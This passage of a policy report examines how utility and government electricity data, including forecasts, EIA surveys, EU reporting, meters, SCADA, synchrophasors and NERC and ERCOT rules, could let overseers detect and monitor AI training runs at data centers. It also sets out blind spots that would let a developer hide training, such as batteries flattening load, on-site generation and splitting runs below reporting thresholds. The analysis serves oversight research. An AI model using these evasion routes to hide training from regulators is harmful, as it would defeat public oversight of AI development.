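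PJM's latest forecast, the 2026 edition, lowered its summer peak by 2,564 MW for 2026, 4,414 MW for 2028 and 1,630 MW for 2031 compared with the previous year's edition. R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* took the 2028 cut as a sign that PJM's check on financial commitments was working. That is plausible, but it does not mean that developers had cancelled 4,400 MW of data centers. PJM attributes the lower figures to electric vehicles and the economy as well as to large loads. It had also tightened its rule for near-term projects, so a project without a commitment could drop out of the 2028 forecast even if its developer had changed nothing. The smaller cut for 2031, when non-firm projects count again, is consistent with the rule change having this effect.

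Even in a zone with one project, a revision can have several causes. If Duquesne's adjustment disappeared from the next forecast, the developer might have cancelled the project, or PJM might have lost confidence in it. If the adjustment doubled, the campus might be twice as big, or the customer might have signed a contract, which would remove the 50 percent discount.

From the 2027 round, PJM plans to have each utility start from its previous year's form and mark additions, delays and cancellations. Anyone allowed to read two successive forms for the sample site should then be able to see whether its opening had been delayed, and by how many months. The same delay might hardly change the published total for the site's zone.

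## Laws and surveys that make data centers report their electricity use

Queue files and forecasts mostly concern electricity that sites may use in the future. A government can learn how much existing sites have used by requiring their operators to report it. The United States has not yet done this nationally, so even its national totals are estimates.

The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates data centers' electricity use from equipment shipments, models of the energy each device uses in a year, and simulations of cooling systems. It projects that data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of the country's electricity, but its scenarios range from 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

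A Harvard-led study instead estimated electricity use site by site. According to Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity*, the researchers multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an estimate of the share of capacity that data centers use. The total was 82 TWh for 403 sites with an average capacity of 39.9 MW, which implies that the sites ran at about 58 percent of capacity. This method may be accurate enough for a national total, but it can be badly wrong for one site. At 58 percent of capacity, the 200 MW sample site would use about 1,020 GWh a year. If it actually averages 150 MW, it uses 1,314 GWh. The difference is enough electricity for almost six training runs of 50 GWh each.

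### The EIA's pilot surveys

EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, began by testing its questions in three voluntary pilot studies, which it announced on March 25, 2026 (EIA, 2026). The studies consisted of web surveys in Texas and Washington State and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. EIA had identified 196 companies that ran data centers in those places.

The same day, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley asked the agency for a mandatory annual survey. They wanted the survey to cover each site's hourly, annual and peak consumption, the prices it pays, and the energy its AI servers use compared with general cloud computing. They also recommended that EIA make the data public.

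EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on April 9. His letter (EIA, 2026) lists topics including annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, the data center's type, year of construction and floor area, cooling, PUE and "server metrics." The list has no hourly or peak figures and no separate figure for AI. Each company was to receive only some of the questions, depending on where its data center was.

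A company had to report on at least one data center in the region, and could apparently choose which. EIA did not explain this rule, but it makes sense for a trial of a questionnaire, because the agency wanted to keep the work light and said that the answers would not be official statistics. However, the rule makes the pilots poor evidence about particular sites. A developer with an old 20 MW data center and a new 200 MW campus could report only the old one, and EIA would learn nothing about the campus.

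The number of companies that answered EIA's survey is unknown. EIA asked for responses by May, but Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results in late November.

### From the pilots to Form EIA-872

Abbey's letter said that EIA expected to finish two rounds of pilots by September 30, 2026, with the second covering at least three more states. It would then develop a mandatory survey. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, leaves unclear whether the date is a deadline for the pilots or the survey. *EIA Plans Mandatory Nationwide Survey of Data Center Energy Use*, from Particle.news, reported that the survey itself would be in place by that date.

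The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey of data centers, Form EIA-872, on November 27, and the public can comment until January 26, 2027. The survey would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, and EIA expects about 1,400 responses. It plans to run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026.

*美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, adds that a campus counts as one data center if its buildings share power and cooling. The sample site could therefore file one report for the whole campus. The low threshold also matters in the scenario where a developer splits a training run among twenty 6 MW clusters. Each cluster would be too small for the large-load rules, but this survey would cover any in the United States.

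It is still unclear whether companies will have to answer the survey. Abbey promised in a letter that it would be mandatory, but Voltgrid News points out that EIA's notice does not specify whether responses are mandatory or list the survey's questions. The Office of Management and Budget must also approve the form.

EIA would publish only aggregate figures, under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality that also limits how the government can use individual answers. The sample site would not be discernible in a national total, since its 1,314 GWh is about 0.7 percent of the 176 TWh that the Congressional Research Service gives for all American data centers in 2023. The published figures would let researchers replace their national estimates with a measured total, but an AI overseer would need the individual answers.

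### Reports from utilities under the new federal law

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. Legal 500's commentary *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) says that Section 2114 of the version senators released in September required new reporting on data-center load. 商傳媒 reports that the Energy Information Administration must add computing sites to Form 861, on which utilities already report their electricity sales and prices each year.

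If utilities continue to fill in that form, the figures will not depend on the data center's cooperation, because a utility can take them from its own billing meters. But those meters do not record the electricity a site generates for itself. Suppose the sample site averages 150 MW over a year and gets 100 MW of that from its own turbines. The site uses 1,314 GWh, but the utility would report 438 GWh.

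An EIA analyst with both forms could check one against the other. If the site's own report gave 1,314 GWh, the 876 GWh difference should match the turbines' output. At a site with no generators, the two figures should be nearly equal, and a large gap would suggest a mistake or a false report.

How much outsiders learn will depend on how finely utilities must break down their sales. EIA publishes Form 861 figures by utility. If a small utility serves only one large data center, a single figure for data center sales could reveal that site's consumption, much as PJM's forecast does for the project near Pittsburgh. For Dominion in Virginia, the figure would combine the consumption of hundreds of buildings.

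The September text defined a reporting entity as an end-user, or a group of end-users in one place, whose main purpose is to house computing equipment. It excluded equipment incidental to another business. The twenty 6 MW clusters would count as twenty separate entities under this definition. The bill's section on electricity costs handled this better because it combined sites under common ownership or control when applying its 20 MW threshold.

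### Bills in Congress and action by states

A pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would apply specifically to AI facilities. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), it would cover any facility, or connected group of facilities, above 50 MW that houses equipment for training or running AI models. Operators would report their environmental impacts each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would post the reports, apart from confidential commercial information, and could fine operators that were more than six months late.

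The fact that a site had filed a report would be evidence that it does AI work, which a total on either EIA form would not be. The report might still omit the site's electricity use if the operator persuaded the agency that the figure was commercially confidential. Representative Don Beyer introduced the bill in June 2026 and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version the next day, but neither is law. A 2024 Senate bill would have made reporting voluntary. Supporters of the new version hope for more progress when Democrats take control of the House in January.

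States can act without waiting for Congress, as Texas did with its audit. But the audit is a single survey, and much of it covers sites that are not yet receiving power, so the electricity figures for those sites are planned use. KEDT reports that Texas lawmakers have since filed several bills to restrict data centers.

Other state laws are about electricity prices. Oregon's POWER Act of 2025 requires regulators to put data centers above 20 MW into their own rate class. A utility then has to know which customers are in the class and how much electricity they use, but this is different from requiring operators to file annual energy reports.

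### The European Union's scheme

The European Union already requires reporting. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, half the threshold that EIA has proposed. The directive exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection.

Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires data center operators to send figures to a European database by May 15 each year. Operators name the site, its owner and its operator, and give its location and the date it began operating. The energy figures include the installed IT power, the site's total consumption and the consumption of the IT equipment alone. Operators also report water use, waste heat, renewable energy, data traffic, and the capacity of their servers and storage.

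If the sample site were in Europe, its operator might report 1,314 GWh in total and 1,051 GWh for the IT equipment. An official could divide the first figure by the second to get a PUE of 1.25 instead of assuming it. The official would also have the names of the owner and operator, though in a leased building the operator could be the landlord rather than the tenant. The regulation has no separate entry for AI training.

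Very little of this information is public. The directive required governments to make operators publish their information, except for trade secrets and other confidential material. But the regulation made each site's entries in the database confidential, so the public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the Union as a whole. European officials have roughly the site-level record that someone overseeing AI training would want.

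### What an annual total shows about training

The sample site would report 1,314 GWh for 2027 whether it ran finished models for customers all year at a steady 150 MW or drew 200 MW during a six-month training run and 100 MW for the rest of the year.

The figures also arrive late. If the sample site's developer trained a model from January to March 2027, the electricity would first appear in the EIA survey conducted in 2028. Under the European scheme, the operator would have until May 15, 2028 to report it, more than 13 months after the run ended. By then the developer could have released the model and be training its successor. Annual reports are more useful for finding sites and checking old claims about them than for monitoring training in progress.

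In *Information Is Power*, a June 2026 paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov proposes that Congress require AI data centers to report the electricity they use for training separately from the electricity they use for inference (running finished models). Her reason is mostly grid planning, since the power draw of a training run can jump or fall in under a second while inference is steadier. The same figures would also be useful to an AI overseer.

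Separate figures for training and inference would be hard to verify. A utility's meter can confirm the total, but only the developer's own logs can confirm how much went to training. At the sample site, the shell company that owns the buildings could report the total but would have to ask its tenant for the breakdown. The form would also need a careful definition of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce large numbers of answers and then trains it on the ones that score well. Producing the answers involves much the same computation as inference, so two honest companies could report the same work under different headings.

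### The argument over wider reporting

One argument for mandatory reporting is that companies disclose little voluntarily. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of thirteen major data-center operators, which found that only Google had published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers separately from the rest of the company. Amazon could report a single figure for its data centers, warehouses and grocery stores. Google's researchers, using company data, estimated that a query to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. An outside researcher, who had to assume the hardware and answer length, had estimated about 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query.

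She compares the situation to the 1973 oil embargo, when the government relied on voluntary figures from energy companies and could not say how severe the shortage was. Congress responded by creating the agencies that became EIA. When she wrote, EIA had only said that it intended to run a mandatory survey, and a new administrator or a budget cut could have ended that plan. The December law probably makes some reporting harder to drop, but a total from each utility would be much less detailed than the separate figures she wants for IT equipment, cooling, on-site generation and type of AI work.

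The main objection to mandatory reporting is commercial secrecy. Berkeley Lab researchers have found that few companies report their data centers' full electricity use because they consider the details proprietary. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor who knew a site's IT load could estimate how many chips it held. Maksimov suggests that the EIA anonymize and aggregate the data before release. That would protect companies from each other, but it would prevent outside researchers from checking a developer's claims about a particular site.

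Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large sites. By EIA's estimates, each response to the new form takes a little under nine hours and costs about $830. A breakdown by type of AI work would take longer, but the operator of a 200 MW campus could afford it.

The industry also dislikes rules aimed at it alone. Josh Levi, who heads the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, complained that a House bill on who pays for grid upgrades had been narrowed to "single out the data center industry," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The same complaint could apply to reporting rules. Warren and Hawley's original request would largely avoid it, because they asked EIA to survey data centers "and other large loads." Requiring every customer above a certain size to report would also be better for oversight, because an operator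 could not escape the survey by describing its data center as something else.

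## Billing meters, control-room telemetry and synchrophasors

An annual total is the sum of many smaller readings, which the utility normally keeps. The substation that serves the sample site could have four kinds of instrument: a billing meter, SCADA sensors, a synchrophasor unit and a fault recorder. Suppose the site draws 200 MW for 15 minutes, except for nine seconds when it draws 100 MW. The table shows what each instrument would record at a typical recording rate, though utilities' settings vary.

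| Instrument | Typical rate | Readings in 15 minutes | Record of the nine-second drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval meter | One every 15 minutes | 1 | 49.75 MWh instead of 50 MWh |
| SCADA | One every 4 seconds | 225 | Two or three readings near 100 MW |
| Synchrophasor unit | 30 a second | 27,000 | About 270 readings near 100 MW |
| Fault recorder | 960 a second or more, in short bursts | Usually none | Nothing, unless the drop triggers it |

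### Interval meters

An interval meter measures energy at the point where the customer's wires meet the utility's, usually in or next to the substation. At a steady 200 MW, the sample site uses 50 MWh in 15 minutes. Utilities buy accurate meters because a lot of money depends on the readings. A common grade is accurate to within 0.2 percent, which at the sample site is 0.1 MWh per reading, or 0.4 MW of average draw. The transformers that reduce the voltage and current to levels the meter can handle add some error.

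The nine-second drop lowers the reading by 0.25 MWh. The meter is accurate enough to register that, but a steady 199 MW would produce the same 49.75 MWh. The readings don't reveal bigger swings either. If the site alternated between 200 MW and 100 MW every two seconds, each reading would be 37.5 MWh, the same as at a steady 150 MW.

The meter records slower changes very well. Its 35,040 readings a year are enough to show the evening when a new building first drew power or a week when half the campus was off. Utilities generally keep the readings for years in case a customer disputes a bill. When a meter or its communications link fails, the utility fills the gap with estimates, so anyone using the records should check which readings were measured.

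### The Texas proposal on meter data

ERCOT already receives interval readings for customers in most of Texas, where the wires company reads the meter and ERCOT uses the data to settle accounts between buyers and sellers of power. But if a city-owned utility or cooperative has stayed out of retail competition, ERCOT can bill it based on the total power flowing into its system, so a 200 MW campus's use may appear only as part of that total.

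In July 2026, the state commission proposed to change this. Its *Proposal for Publication of Amendments to §25.192 and §25.193* (2026) would require these utilities to give ERCOT access to "settlement-quality meter data for each large load customer" in their territory. Settlement-quality data are readings that the utility has checked well enough for companies to base payments to each other on them. The proposal uses the definition of a large-load customer in the interconnection rule, §25.194, so Senate Bill 6's threshold of 75 MW would apply.

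The commission wants the data to divide the cost of transmission lines. A utility's share currently depends on how much power its customers draw when ERCOT's demand peaks in each of June, July, August and September. Large customers can often save money by cutting their draw at those times. If the sample site's draw falls sharply for an hour on a hot August afternoon, the operator may be avoiding a charge, so the drop is not enough to show that a training run has ended. The proposal would use the peaks of all twelve months, each measured over 30 minutes, which might spread such drops through the year.

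It would also make bills worse evidence of what a site uses. A large customer would start paying for the capacity available to it as soon as the utility could supply it, even if the site had not energized, and would owe a minimum charge after that. The sample site could receive a large bill while its buildings were still empty, and only the meter readings would show that.

The proposal had not become a rule by late November. Kovaleski's *Oncor analysis projects $1.2B in Texas residential transmission savings over 10 years* still described the changes as proposals in mid-November. Ring's *Latest Texas PUC Staff Transmission Cost Recovery Rules* reported that the commission's staff had since filed more edits, but no draft for adoption. Senate Bill 6 gives the commission until December 31, 2026, to amend its rules on transmission charges, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas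 PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*. The commission could probably meet that deadline without adopting the meter-data requirement.

### SCADA

SCADA sensors at the substation measure voltage, power flow and whether each breaker (a switch that connects or disconnects a line) is open or closed. A small on-site computer sends these values to the utility's control room, and the utility passes some of them on to the grid operator. Control-room staff care more about speed than precision, so an error of 1 percent, or 2 MW at the sample site, would rarely matter to them.

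An overseer with a reading every four seconds could tell a short, deep drop from a long, shallow one. The breaker positions in the SCADA log can also show, to the second, when the utility first energized the line, whereas an interconnection file gives the customer's planned start date.

The log can mislead when the draw changes faster than the sensor reports. The site that alternates between 200 MW and 100 MW every two seconds repeats its pattern every four seconds, so a reading every four seconds would catch it at the same point each time. The control room could then log a steady 200 MW or a steady 100 MW. Real timing is never that exact, so in practice the log would probably jump between the two. The billing meter would still record 37.5 MWh, an average of 150 MW. Someone who compared the two files would know that the log was missing something, although neither file shows the swing itself.

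More detail can disappear in storage. Utilities keep old SCADA readings in a database called a historian, which often saves a new value only if it differs from the last one by more than a set amount. If that amount is 5 MW, a 4 MW swing will appear on the control-room screen but never reach the archive. Utilities also differ in how long they keep the data. An overseer who asks about a training run from two years ago might get only hourly averages, which are coarser than the billing data.

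### Synchrophasors and fault recorders

A synchrophasor unit measures the size and timing of the voltage and current waves, commonly 30 or 60 times a second, and an analyst can calculate power from these measurements. At 30 readings a second, the unit would take 60 readings in each two-second half of the alternating pattern, enough to show the shape of the swing clearly. That rate is 15 times what Kimpson and colleagues needed to pick out large training runs in their simulations. The usual technical standard allows a combined error in size and timing of 1 percent under steady conditions.

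Each unit takes its time from a satellite clock, so an analyst can line up recordings from distant substations. If the power draws of two campuses rose and fell together to within a fraction of a second, the campuses might be sharing a training job. A grid disturbance can also change both draws at once, so the analyst would have to check the voltage before concluding this.

Utilities and grid operators collect synchrophasor data mainly to monitor the stability of the transmission system. They tend to put the units at important substations and power plants, so there may be none at a customer's connection. One unit taking 30 readings a second produces almost 2.6 million a day for each quantity it measures, and because of this volume some companies keep the full record only briefly unless something has gone wrong.

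Fault recorders are faster still, but they save only a short record of the electrical wave when something unusual, such as a sudden fall in voltage, triggers them. NERC's standards require at least 960 samples a second at the substations they cover, and the data must remain available for ten days. These records are well suited to working out how a fault spread. They are much less useful for monitoring a data center's ordinary work, because a change in computing that causes no trouble on the grid will probably not trigger the recorder. Ten days is also a short time for an outside agency to learn of an event and ask for the file.

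### Blind spots

Suppose the shell company rents half of the sample site to the AI developer and half to a cloud-computing company. If the developer stops a 60 MW job just as the cloud company starts using more power, the total at the utility's meter may barely change. If the shell company has a meter on each hall, those readings would show each tenant's use, but the utility may not have them.

A campus can also have several utility meters, perhaps in the names of several companies. Five 40 MW accounts look like five mid-sized customers until someone notices that they share a fence or a substation. An analyst with interval readings can then add up the five accounts for each quarter hour. Adding up monthly peaks can overstate the site's peak. If two groups of buildings each peak at 120 MW but at different times, the peaks on their bills add up to 240 MW, even if the whole site never drew more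 than 200 MW.

On-site generation is harder to correct for. Suppose the sample site's own turbines supply half of its 200 MW and then fail. The grid makes up the difference, so the reading on the utility's meter doubles even though the computers are using the same amount of power. A synchrophasor unit on the utility's line could time the jump to a fraction of a second, but the overseer would still need a meter on the turbines to explain it.

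Batteries mostly hide the pattern of use rather than the total. At the site that alternates every two seconds, a 50 MW battery could charge during each low period and discharge during each high one, leaving a steady 150 MW on the utility's side. Every instrument in the table would then record a flat line. Each charge would be only about 28 kWh, less than many electric cars hold, though the battery would need equipment able to deliver 50 MW. The battery returns most of the energy it takes in, so losses would make the monthly total only slightly too high, and it would still be good evidence of how much electricity the site used.

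Finally, the nearest fast recorder may be several miles from the site, on a line that also serves a town and other data centers. Whether an analyst could pick out one campus depends on how much power the other customers draw. Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a PJM presentation with preliminary findings from Dominion, puts the maximum data center load at 4,248 MW in the Loudoun County cluster and 384 MW in the East Richmond cluster. The sample site would make up less than 5 percent of the Loudoun County load and more than half of the East Richmond load.

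### The Virginia disturbance of July 2024

On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center load suddenly left the grid in Northern Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to the failure of a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from surges, on a 230-kilovolt line at about 7 p.m. Automatic switches at both ends of the line tried three times to restore it, but the fault was permanent and each attempt re-energized it. After the first attempt, the two ends reconnected at different times, so there were six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

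A 42-millisecond dip lasts about two and a half cycles of the grid's alternating current. A fault recorder taking 960 samples a second would capture about 40 samples during the dip. A synchrophasor unit would take one or two readings, and SCADA would most likely miss the dip. NERC gives the time of all six dips to the millisecond, so its figures probably came from fault recorders or equally fast instruments.

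Investigators could also tell that about 1,260 MW of the load disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not come back for hours. Utility equipment had not disconnected any of the 1,500 MW, so the customers' own equipment must have done it. Investigators could not tell from the grid's recordings why so much of the load stayed connected through two dips and disconnected at the third.

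NERC learned why the load dropped by talking to the data centers' owners. Data centers have backup systems that take over as soon as the voltage dips. Most battery systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites instead use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and their staff typically have to reconnect to the grid by hand. The owners also described a control scheme that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moves the site to backup power until someone switches it back. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, a set of NERC slides (Bauer, 2025), calls this "3 strikes you're out." NERC attributes most of the lost load to this scheme.

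Investigators could have worked out part of this from a fast recording at each site's connection. A flywheel site would have disconnected from the grid at the first dip and stayed off. An ordinary battery site would have reconnected within moments, and a site that counted dips would have disconnected at the third and stayed off. NERC's published charts show the load of the whole system, and the review does not divide the 1,500 MW among sites or types of backup equipment, or list the data that investigators wanted but could not get. Even a recording at every connection would not have shown each building's control settings or whether its computers kept running.

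Whether the servers kept running matters for AI oversight, because backup power could have let a site continue training a model while its utility meter read zero. If the sample site had been at full load and had switched to backup power at the third dip, its interval meter would have recorded about 2.2 MWh for that quarter hour instead of 50, and then nothing while the site stayed off the grid. In three hours on diesel generators, the site could use as much as 600 MWh that the meter would not record.

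Official figures for later events differ by more than the sample site's entire load. For a similar disturbance in February 2025, PJM gives about 1,500 MW, while Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes NERC's chief engineer as saying 1.8 GW. On July 22, 2026, a fault on another 230-kilovolt line led to the largest such transfer PJM has had. Wharton puts it at about 3,800 MW, while Dominion's timeline lists two losses that morning totaling 4,069 MW, although some load may have returned between them.

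The times do not match either. PJM's total demand had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, but Dominion's timeline puts the second loss, of 1,099 MW, at 7:57:40. Grid operators generally calculate total demand from the output of power plants and the flows across their borders, so PJM could measure the drop without knowing which customers had caused it. Dominion's analysis of its protection equipment did identify one data center, which had fed power back into the fault. A recording from the right place can evidently show what one customer did, at least during a fault.

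Maksimov wants FERC and NERC to expand real-time measurement of large loads, partly to close the gaps that investigators face after a disturbance. In May 2026, NERC sent grid companies a highest-level alert covering fault recorders and other instruments at computing sites. NERC (2026) had told an ERCOT working group beforehand that the companies would have to answer its 30 questions but not install anything.

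## Registration and telemetry duties under NERC and ERCOT rules

NERC addressed its May 2026 alert to grid companies because its existing rules gave it no authority over data-center companies. It keeps a registry of the companies that must follow its reliability standards. According to the law firm Steptoe, companies have almost always had to register because they own or run power plants or transmission lines, and customers have not been registered. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) describes customers' demand as an input to the standards. The utility has to plan for the sample site's 200 MW, but the shell company has no duties to NERC.

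The Federal Power Act covers users of the grid as well as its owners and operators, so NERC can change this by revising its own rules, with FERC's approval. On April 1, 2026, NERC proposed adding a new category to its registry, the "computational load entity." Companies in that category would have enforceable federal duties, including handing over data. According to NERC slides published by ESIG (2026), an association of power-system engineers, regional bodies would handle registration day to day, and companies could apply for exceptions.

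### Who would have to register

NERC's April draft covered sites that draw 20 MW or more, connect at 60 kilovolts or above, and have at least 1 MW of IT load. On August 19, NERC replaced it with a second draft. According to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an employee of the Houston utility CenterPoint, the second draft covers sites that "primarily" contain computing equipment and have a connected load of at least 50 MW, supplied at 100 kilovolts or above. ERCOT's large-load category starts at 75 MW, has no minimum voltage, and includes factories.

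The three tests give different answers for the same sites:

| Site | NERC, April | NERC, August | ERCOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample site: 200 MW at 138 kV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data center: 40 MW at 138 kV | Yes | No | No |
| Data center: 60 MW at 69 kV | Yes | No | No |
| Campus with four separate 15 MW connections at 138 kV | No | Yes | No |
| Factory: 100 MW at 138 kV, including a 2 MW server room | Yes | No | Yes |
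| Data center: 6 MW | No | No | No |

The August test is better at excluding ordinary industry. It also adds up a site's connections, whereas the April draft, as Steptoe quotes it, applied to a "single point of interconnection." Under the April draft, a developer could have avoided registration by keeping each connection under 20 MW.

NERC gave up some coverage in exchange. Using NERC's data and a commercial database, Brinckman estimates that American data centers will total 79,502 MW by the end of 2027, including 41,827 MW already running. The August test would cover 86 percent of that total, missing about 11,300 MW, while a 75 MW threshold would cover 80 percent. Because the missed sites are the smaller ones, the August test would leave out a larger share of sites than of megawatts.

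The second draft also split the computational load entity into Computational Load Owners, which own and maintain sites, and Computational Load Operators, which operate them. NERC (2026) says it revised the draft in response to comments. The split could help an overseer, because the shell company would register as the owner of the sample site and the AI developer might have to register as its operator. But if the shell company or a contractor runs the power and cooling while the developer runs only the servers, the developer may not count as the operator, in which case its name would stay out of the registry.

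### The standards and their progress

FERC made NERC's proposed timetable binding on July 16. The schedule "is not optional," said FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), FERC ordered NERC to file the first standards by December 31, 2026, and said it expected the registry criteria by the same date.

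The draft has three new standards, CLO-001-1, CLO-002-1 and CLO-003-1 (NERC, 2026). They borrow heavily from standards that already apply to grid companies and generators, so the older standards give a fair idea of what data centers would have to do.

CLO-001 covers connection studies and modeling data. An owner would have to give planners the data they need to simulate the site, and some of its models come from standards that require checking a simulation against the equipment's real behavior. That check is useful to an overseer because it gives someone outside the company a reason to notice when a site does not match its description.

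CLO-002 covers operating data and communications. Under the standards it borrows from, a grid operator lists the data it needs, with a format and a schedule, and the companies that receive the list must supply the data. If CLO-002 works the same way, the grid operator will decide how often a data center sends readings. The sample site might then send a reading every few seconds if it were in one region and every minute if it were in another.

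CLO-003 covers protection settings and the recording of disturbances. It would address a weakness in the investigation of the 2024 Virginia event, when NERC had to rely on data-center owners to explain why their equipment had disconnected. A second phase will cover how a site must perform during a disturbance, and NERC must submit a plan for that phase to FERC by March 1, 2027.

Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October with the 50 MW and 100-kilovolt thresholds unchanged. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) had targeted December for the board's vote. But Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November. The board has to approve standards before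 NERC can file them, so it presumably voted before December. In August, Brinckman estimated that FERC would approve the package in the first quarter of 2027. Each standard has its own implementation plan, so the first data may arrive well after that.

### The argument over registering customers

Steptoe warns data-center companies of "substantial" enforcement risk. It expects their duties to extend beyond paperwork to real-time coordination with grid operators, staff training, and limits on how fast a site may change its power draw. FERC can enforce NERC's standards itself. Steptoe calculates that a company found to have broken a standard aimed at preventing an event like Virginia's could be fined $17.5 million, though a good compliance program could cut that by half or more. This figure is close to a worst case because it is based on the whole 1,500 MW that disconnected in Virginia, which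 belonged to several owners.

Another objection is that registration may be unnecessary, because utilities can already make requirements a condition of connecting a customer. NERC's working group on large loads replied in a March 2026 report that the companies already on the registry "cannot adequately address" several high-impact risks. Responses to NERC's September 2025 alert also showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads.

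That is good evidence of a gap, but registration may not be the only way to fill it. Grid companies that lacked procedures in 2025 could adopt them, as PJM is trying to do through its connection rules. The better argument for registration is that it applies to data centers that are already connected, over which a utility has much less leverage.

NERC has accepted a narrower complaint, that one failure could count as two violations. Its existing connection standards already mention customers' facilities in general terms. Brinckman explains that NERC will therefore remove computational sites from those standards when it adds them to the new ones.

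### The Level 3 alert

NERC did not want to wait for the standards before acting. In March, according to the American Public Power Association, it said that an alert would start reducing the risk "right away" while the regulatory process continued. Level 3 is the highest of NERC's alert levels, and NERC had issued only two such alerts before. The board voted for this one on April 16, and NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) contains the draft it approved, which NERC's chief executive could still adjust before publication on May 4. The draft lists seven "essential actions":

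1. Planners list the data they need to model computational loads, and transmission owners add the list to their connection requirements.
2. Planners study, at least once a year, how close areas with computational loads are to becoming unstable.
3. Planning coordinators expand the list of changes at a site that trigger a new study.
4. Transmission owners set up a process for testing computational loads before and after they connect.
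5. Planners and transmission owners correct weaknesses on the grid, so that ordinary faults do not cut off these customers.
6. Transmission owners install fault recorders for these sites or get access to recorders the customers already have.
7. Control rooms set up direct communication with the sites and send them operating instructions.

The first action matters most for AI oversight. Planners are to collect each site's minimum and maximum power draw in megawatts, any expected growth, and the share used by IT equipment. The sample site would report 80 percent, which gives its PUE of 1.25. Planners are also to collect each site's protective equipment settings, the conditions under which it switches to on-site generation, and how fast its draw can change. A site that could drop 100 MW in one second would have to declare a ramp rate of 6,000 MW per minute.

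Planners are also to ask what the site is for. NERC's examples are traditional computing and storage, AI training, and cryptocurrency mining, and a site with several uses may give a percentage for each. Neither ERCOT's load categories nor PJM's forecast form has an entry for AI training, so the answer could be the first utility record to identify the sample site as a place where a company trains models. However, the answer would come from the customer. NERC's examples also do not include running finished models, so a company that both trains and runs models at the site would have to decide how to describe its use.

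The third action could keep that answer current because it covers "repurposing." NERC's example is a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training facility. The site's total draw might stay the same, so billing meter readings might not show the change.

In the fourth action, NERC recommends testing a site at full load and at no load with its computing equipment "installed and operational." A dated test report would be much better evidence that the chips had arrived than a planned energization date.

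None of this binds a data-center owner. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, but they are not bound to carry out the actions, and the draft rules out penalties for failing to do so. In its July update, NERC wrote that companies "must implement" the actions, which overstates the duty in the draft. If the sample site's shell company refused to describe its tenant's work, the utility could insist only if the utility's own connection terms allowed it.

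NERC also did not ask for the customer data. It mostly asked multiple-choice questions, such as whether a planner's modeling requirements include the first action and, if not, in which year they will. NERC was to send FERC an anonymized report within 30 days of the August deadline. The report could show how many grid companies have begun asking about AI training, but the answers from individual sites would remain in the planners' files.

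### Telemetry and ride-through rules in ERCOT and PJM

ERCOT does not depend on NERC's registry for its data. It makes its rules through numbered revision requests, which stakeholders debate and the state commission approves. The main one for large customers is NPRR1234, approved on May 15, 2025, with a companion change to the planning guide, PGRR115. It created the 75 MW category that Senate Bill 6 then wrote into law, and it set modeling standards for loads of 25 MW or more. A 40 MW data center would fall outside both Senate Bill 6 and NERC's August test, but it should appear as a separate load in ERCOT's computer model of the grid.

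Most live readings from such a site come from its transmission company's SCADA sensors, and ERCOT generally expects them at least every ten seconds. A customer can also choose to sell ERCOT the ability to raise or lower its demand on command, as some cryptocurrency mines do. The company that represents the customer in the market then sends ERCOT the customer's power draw about every two seconds, along with the highest and lowest draw the customer can manage at the time.

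An overseer would learn more from a site that sells this service, but would need ERCOT's instructions to the site to tell which drops in the site's power draw ERCOT had requested. Even the faster rate gives only a quarter of the readings that Kimpson and colleagues needed to identify large training runs.

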